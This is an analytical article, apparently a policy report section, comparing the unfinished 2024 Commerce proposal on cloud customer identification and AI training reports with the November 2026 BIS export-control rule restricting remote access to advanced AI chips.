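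Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) of CSET, by contrast, wanted allies to copy the rule. If allied governments imposed the same duties, a customer could not avoid them by moving from an American cloud to a French or Japanese one. CCIA's objection still applies to repressive governments, but the US and its allies could coordinate without them.

Feldgoise and Dohmen gave two main reasons for starting with the identity checks and delaying the AI reports until allies had matching rules. Allied governments would probably object if their AI companies had to use American cloud providers that would give Washington information about their models. Developers, both honest and malicious, could also avoid the reports by renting from a foreign provider.

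Feldgoise and Dohmen acknowledged that the second reason also applies to the identity checks. They wanted allies to harmonise those rules too, but did not make this a condition for starting. There is a good argument for treating the two duties differently, because a hacker who switches to a foreign cloud provider at least loses the cover of an American address, while an AI developer who switches gives up nothing comparable and leaves the US government with less influence over the model.

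Feldgoise and Dohmen also thought BIS had not explained the AI reports well enough to persuade anyone abroad. The proposal described how hackers misuse servers, but not why the government should watch the training of large models rather than their use. Criminals do not need to train a model, and some had already used Llama 2, which Meta had published for anyone to download. Feldgoise and Dohmen wrote that if BIS was worried about dangers other than cyberattacks, it should name them.

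Waiting would have made little difference at first, since a reporting requirement with the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold might have produced no reports by mid-2025. But Feldgoise and Dohmen did not say how many allies had to agree, or what BIS should do if they refused. BIS could have limited the condition to the few countries with enough AI chips to offer developers a real alternative. Even then, Chinese clouds would have remained outside the arrangement.

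BSA proposed a different kind of coordination, in which each developer would report its use of computing power to its own government, and partner governments would share the reports. A French developer would report to the French government, instead of an American company reporting on it to the US government. This would address much of the allies' objection, but it would not work for a Chinese developer, because the Chinese government would have no reason to share the information.

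### Special measures

The power to ban foreign customers raised the same concern about lost business. Under § 7.307 of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, the Secretary of Commerce could open a case on their own initiative or after a referral from another agency or a cloud provider. The Secretary would consult six other senior officials, including the Secretaries of State and the Treasury, and publish an unclassified explanation of any decision. The section does not provide a hearing for the people affected.

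The proposal would justify acting against a whole country if it had a "significant number" of malicious users or sellers, but it does not define that number or compare it with the number of honest customers. If 500 of a country's 500,000 customers misused American servers, that would be only one in a thousand, but 500 might still count as significant. Countries with large hosting industries would be the most likely to meet such a test.

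The Secretary would have to consider a measure's harm to American providers' competitive position and to legitimate business, as well as its effects on national security, criminal investigations, supply chains, foreign policy and public health. The Secretary could still impose a ban after considering these factors. BSA also wanted the Secretary to consider whether diplomacy had been exhausted and whether the measure would increase the use of foreign clouds. Both would be reasonable additions, and the second would make the Secretary examine the argument that customers would leave American providers in a specific case, where evidence might be available.

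The power to impose a country-wide ban could deter customers even if Commerce never used it. An honest company that passed an identity check could still lose its account because of how other people in its country behaved. A company choosing a provider for the next ten years might therefore prefer one that Commerce could not order to close its account. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had heard this objection in 2021, said it had tried to minimise the cost to American businesses.

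The objection is sound, but the new power would add less risk than it seems to. A president can already sanction a country under IEEPA, and companies in countries on bad terms with Washington already have to consider that risk. A ban on cloud accounts in Germany or Japan would be extraordinary under either power. BIS could have reassured customers there by requiring evidence that a country's government had refused to help before the Secretary could restrict everyone in that country.

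The measures would also be slow to take effect. Under the regulation, no provider would have to act until 180 days after the decision, though according to the preamble a decision would take effect 30 days after publication. Since a measure would expire after 365 days unless extended, the longer delay would leave only 185 days of required enforcement. Six months' notice would help honest customers leave in an orderly way, but it would also give an attacker plenty of time to find another server.

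### Limiting the rule to countries of concern

The joint letter proposes limiting AI reports to "countries of concern" to avoid damaging relations with allies, but it does not list these countries. In its 2024 notice on personal data, the Justice Department used the same phrase for China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

Such a limit would spare developers like France's Mistral and give their governments much less to object to. It would also let Commerce concentrate on the customers it was most worried about. But if the rule went by the customer's address, a Chinese developer could rent the machines through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the provider would not have to report anything.

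Commerce could instead base the rule on ownership and treat a subsidiary as coming from its parent company's country, which would catch the simplest version of the scheme. But under the proposal's 25 percent threshold, five Chinese investors who each owned 20 percent of a company would not count as beneficial owners unless one of them exercised substantial control. An independent Singaporean company could also train the model under contract for a Chinese client. The proposed rule covers training "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, and a country limit would need to keep those words and apply them to the client.

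The limit would therefore depend on good identity checks. In a separate comment on chip export controls, CSET warned that Chinese entities may hide their location or identity, and that controls on cloud access rely heavily on how well providers know their customers. Voci wanted to limit both the AI reports and the identity checks to countries of concern. The provider would then no longer have to check the Singaporean subsidiary's identity, although that check is its best chance of discovering the Chinese parent.

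As a fallback, Voci asked for an exemption for allies and trading partners, such as NATO members, the Five Eyes intelligence partners, the Quad and countries with free-trade agreements. Singapore has such an agreement, so the subsidiary would be exempt even under this narrower request. But Ireland and Austria belong to none of these groups. Providers would have to check Irish customers but not German ones, which seems poorly suited to calming relations with the EU.

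Exempting allies would also recreate the problem of telling Americans from foreigners. An attacker who might have pretended to be American could pretend to be Canadian instead, so providers would still have to check the claim. Voci suggested considering whether a country has a legal assistance treaty with the United States or has joined the Budapest Convention, an international agreement on cybercrime. Those ties would help investigators get evidence from an ally only if they knew which ally to ask, and they might ask the wrong one if the provider had accepted a false address without checking it.

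## What became of the proposal, and the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Commerce has not issued the 2024 proposal as a final rule and, as far as the public record shows, has not withdrawn it. The proposal is still on file under the government tracking number RIN 0694-AJ35. It has no legal force, so no American cloud provider has had to adopt a customer identification programme (CIP) or report a foreign training run because of it. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead used export controls to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips, in a rule that is binding.

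### What is left of the 2024 proposal

Commerce could still finish the rule, because proposed rules do not expire, but it would have trouble requiring cloud providers to report foreign AI training. Under IEEPA, an agency can use only the powers a president has delegated to it. The power to require these reports came from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order and told them to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his AI policy.

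Trump's 2021 order is still in force. It relies on a cyber emergency that lapses each year unless the president continues it, and the March 2026 notice continuing the emergency cites the order. Commerce therefore still has presidential authority for the identity checks, the exemption for abuse prevention and the special measures. But the order set a deadline only for proposing these rules, so Commerce can leave them unfinished without missing another deadline.

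The duty on foreign resellers is a harder case. It came from Biden's order, but the 2021 order had already required Commerce to cover a foreign "sub-lessee", and Commerce could argue that this term includes a reseller's customers. A critic could answer that Biden would not have needed to add the duty if the 2021 order already imposed it.

The comments on the proposal date from April 2024, and the market for AI computing has changed a great deal since then. Commerce would probably have to ask for new comments before issuing a final rule, because a court might not accept a rule based on outdated information about the market.

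### Export controls and rented computing before 2026

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore often rent one in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules.

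In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much broader control on the chips themselves. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule, would have required exporters to get licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the destination. It also added a control on the weights of certain AI models. The rule formally took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra (2025).

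The diffusion rule offered large cloud companies a general authorisation to build data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. To qualify, an American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least three quarters in the United States and close allies combined. It could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country, and its data centres had to meet security standards. These quotas limited where American companies could put their machines, unlike the 2024 proposal, which was about who used them.

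BIS never enforced the diffusion rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would abandon the rule. Industry and partner governments had protested against the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

On the same day, BIS published guidance on chips used to train AI models, warning that existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence could apply to cloud computing. For example, an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use its chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model would be used for such weapons or for military intelligence. American companies could also break the rules by supporting such training. But cloud providers seldom know what a customer will do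 with a model, so the guidance probably applied to few ordinary rentals.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks then returned as a condition of chip sales. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The company receiving the chips must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The licence applicant must also list remote users that are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. These requirements apply only to companies that want a licence, and a company that doesn't want to disclose this information can choose not to apply.

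Congress was working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export-control statute to remote access. The House passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in 2025, arguing that controls on physical exports still let China reach American technology "through the cloud". By November 2026 the House had passed the new bill, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026), but it had not become law.

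### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on public display on 16 November 2026. The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", as a recent executive order requires, but it covers much the same advanced AI chips and servers as earlier controls. BIS did not need the Remote Access Security Act to issue the rule, because it controls the chips in a data centre instead of treating their rental as an export.

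An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

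Suppose a data centre in Malaysia orders 2,000 advanced chips and plans to rent half of them to a Chinese AI company. If the seller knows about the plan, it needs a licence before shipping them. If the data centre instead signs the Chinese customer a year after delivery, the data centre needs the licence, even though the chips have not moved. Export regulations can cover this because they define an "in-country transfer" to include a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country.

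The control applies whether or not the data centre's owner is American. A supplier also can't avoid it by building the chips into a foreign-made server. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't use this exemption when they know the chips are intended for a prohibited use.

The new restriction depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on which foreign country the data centre is in. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), in the trade publication CyberScoop, described the rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries. But BIS already controlled chips going to those countries, and the new restriction concerns data centres elsewhere that serve companies from them.

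### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

- Chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750
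- Rental for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour: 750 × 2,160 × $2 = $3.24 million
- Time for those chips to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 40 percent of their maximum: about 10.6 years

The threshold is far lower than the one in Biden's order. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days would take about 32,150 such chips, 43 times as many as the new rule allows without a licence. A data centre with newer, faster chips would reach the limit with fewer than 750.

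It is also much easier to apply. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have had to judge whether a customer was training a model, how large the model would be and perhaps what it could do. A data-centre operator can calculate TPP from the list of chips it makes available, before the customer runs anything. The result is the same whether the customer trains a model or runs an existing one, and BIS says it is concerned about both. Feldgoise and Dohmen had criticised the 2024 proposal for not explaining why the government should monitor the training of models but not their use.

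BIS also partly addressed divided workloads by applying the limit to "linked" data centres together, as well as to single ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as networked sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator therefore could not avoid the limit by putting 500 chips in each of two linked data centres. A Chinese company might still rent 750 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but it would need 43 operators to match the 32,150-chip training run, and their chips could not easily work together on one model.

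The rule's effect on operators depends heavily on whether BIS counts Chinese customers together or separately. Ten Chinese companies with 100 chips each would put a data centre over the limit if BIS counts them together, but if it counts each one separately, the data centre could rent those companies 7,500 chips in total without a licence. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in others. Morrison Foerster expected the threshold and the counting method to be key issues in comments on the rule, and suggested that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

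### What a data centre must know about its customers

BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers and look for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in Macau or the embargoed countries. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by using a subsidiary in Singapore, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China. The rule also covers indirect access and computing power supplied "for" a Chinese company, which should include a Singaporean contractor that trains a model for a Chinese client.

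The headquarters test also has a weak point. A company that several Chinese investors own in equal shares might have no parent company. If its headquarters really were in Singapore, due diligence would reveal the investors' nationality, but that might not trigger the licence requirement. A Chinese company that moved its real headquarters abroad might also fall outside the test. BIS could still use other controls against a company it considered dangerous, such as adding it to the Entity List of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements.

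Customers have as much reason to lie as they would have had under the 2024 proposal, but a data centre has far fewer of them to investigate, because renting a few ordinary servers involves far less than 750 advanced chips. It can justify spending several days finding the owners of a customer that will pay $3 million for three months. The objections about free services, small web hosts and people who need anonymity mostly no longer apply, for the same reason.

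Under one exception, it matters again what customers do with the chips. A data centre does not need a licence under this part of the rule for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. BIS says these do not pose the same national security threat. A Chinese social media company could apparently rent thousands of chips for this purpose. But the same chips can train a language model, so somebody would have to make sure the customer does not use them for that instead.

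The provider could require the customer to certify its use and then watch for changes in network traffic, much as commenters and researchers suggested for the AI reports. This would catch a careless customer more easily than one determined to hide its use. Recommender systems are AI models that also need training, so evidence of training would not prove that the customer had broken its promise.

### The five added countries

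A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present a higher risk of diversion to unauthorised destinations. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

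This licence requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as the exporter meets reporting requirements. Amazon could therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, while a Malaysian competitor buying the same chips would need one. The exemption favours American companies, whereas in 2024 they complained that they alone would have to check their customers.

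The exclusion covers only the country licence, so the restriction on remote access would still apply if Amazon's Malaysian data centre rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. American ownership may make it less likely that a whole shipment of chips disappears, but it does not change what a customer can do with rented chips.

### When the rule took effect

Under its own text, the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published it. The Associated Press had written on 16 November that the rule "took effect immediately", while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips at overseas* (2026) reported that it would take effect in 90 days.

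The 90-day period applies to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the affected companies before the rule was published. To continue, they must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". BIS does not commit in the rule's introduction to deciding applications within that time, so an operator that applied promptly could be in breach while waiting for a decision. The same could have happened to applicants for the abuse-prevention exemption in 2024. Johnson described the 90 days as applying to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but BIS gave shipments already in transit a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

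There may also be a dispute over whether past arrangements were lawful. Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions to show that it had reason to think its rentals were lawful. That defence is weaker for a chip sale in which the seller knew that a Chinese company would be the real user, because BIS already required licences for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries.

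### The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule compared

| | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule on remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Never final | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Legal basis | IEEPA and the cyber emergency | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Trigger | A foreign customer's account; for AI reports, the training of a large model | Supplying chips for, or switching them to, a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to certain companies |
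| Customers covered | Foreign persons from every country | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| Who bears the duty | American IaaS providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Chip exporters and the owners or operators of overseas data centres, whatever their nationality |
| What the government receives | Yearly certifications and a report on each covered training deal | Licence applications that let it decide in advance |
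| What the rule forbids | Serving customers in breach of the CIP requirements, or after a ban by the Secretary | Providing significant computing power to those companies without a licence |

Unlike the 2024 AI reports, the 2026 rule lets BIS stop a customer by refusing a licence before the customer gets the chips. But it gives BIS much less information about other customers than the reports would have. A French or Saudi developer could train an enormous model on rented chips without BIS learning anything about it from this part of the rule.

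The new rule also addresses the argument that customers would move to foreign clouds. A foreign provider that depends on American chips has to follow it too, and could lose access to new chips if it doesn't. The 2024 proposal would have given the US leverage over a foreign company only if that company resold an American provider's service. The new rule's leverage will last only as long as foreign data centres need American technology, and it doesn't extend to a Chinese cloud company that runs Chinese chips.

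The 2026 rule seems to leave out data centres in the United States, probably unintentionally. Selling a chip to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, nor is it an in-country transfer, which has to take place in a foreign country. BIS describes its aim as controlling computing power in "foreign data centers". So if a Beijing company rents 1,000 chips in Virginia, the new licence requirement appears not to apply, and neither does any duty to report, because the 2024 proposal never took effect. The older controls on weapons and military intelligence could still apply if the provider knew of such a use.

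The public also had less opportunity to object to the 2026 rule than to the 2024 proposal, because an interim final rule takes effect before the agency considers comments. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 export-control statute to skip prior notice and comment. That statute also exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. Companies that disliked the 2024 proposal could write comments with a later lawsuit in mind, but they now have much less legal leverage over BIS. IEEPA's limits on regulating information don't apply either, since the rule has a different legal basis.

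### Reactions to the rule

The first reactions came mainly from politicians and law firms. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) as an "important step" towards keeping chips out of the wrong hands.

It is too early to know the cloud industry's position. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and neither the large cloud companies nor the associations that led the opposition in 2024 appear to have published a detailed response in the rule's first weeks. Morrison Foerster advised data-centre operators and cloud providers to consider raising concerns with the government, directly or through trade associations. Its note helps predict what companies will dispute, but it doesn't show what any particular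 company thinks.

American hyperscalers have some reason to be less hostile this time. They do not need the country licence in the five added countries, most of their customers are unaffected, and their foreign competitors face the same limit on Chinese customers. They could still object to the cost of tracing ownership, the 90-day deadline or the loss of Chinese business abroad.

### Whether the 2024 comments influenced later policy

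Two features of the 2026 rule resemble what commenters requested in 2024. It covers only certain countries, as the associations' joint letter suggested for AI reports, and it uses a measure of computing power, as BSA wanted. But officials could easily have made both choices without the comments. Export controls have long singled out embargoed countries, and BIS was using TPP to define controlled chips before it published the 2024 proposal.

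BIS gives a different origin for the rule. Its introduction calls the restriction "a logical extension of existing controls" on sending chips to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule has a new docket, BIS-2026-0628, and a new tracking number, so it is not formally a later stage of the 2024 proceeding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If that is accurate, BIS, which received the 2024 comments, was not the rule's main author.

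There is much stronger evidence that a scandal over chip sales was the immediate cause of the rule. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported for NPR that Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned a few days before the rule came out, following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

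The scandal explains the rule's timing better than its content. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing a long-expected rule that could help Commerce answer its critics. The House had already voted for similar controls, and BIS had issued its guidance on foreign cloud providers 18 months earlier.

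Protests from companies helped bring down the diffusion rule on chips, according to Morrison Foerster. But those companies were objecting to limits on where they could sell chips and build data centres, and they did so a year after the comment period on the cloud proposal closed. No official account links the 2024 comments to the decision to leave that proposal unfinished. Commerce might have dropped it because of the objections, because Trump rescinded Biden's order, or because export controls seemed a better tool.
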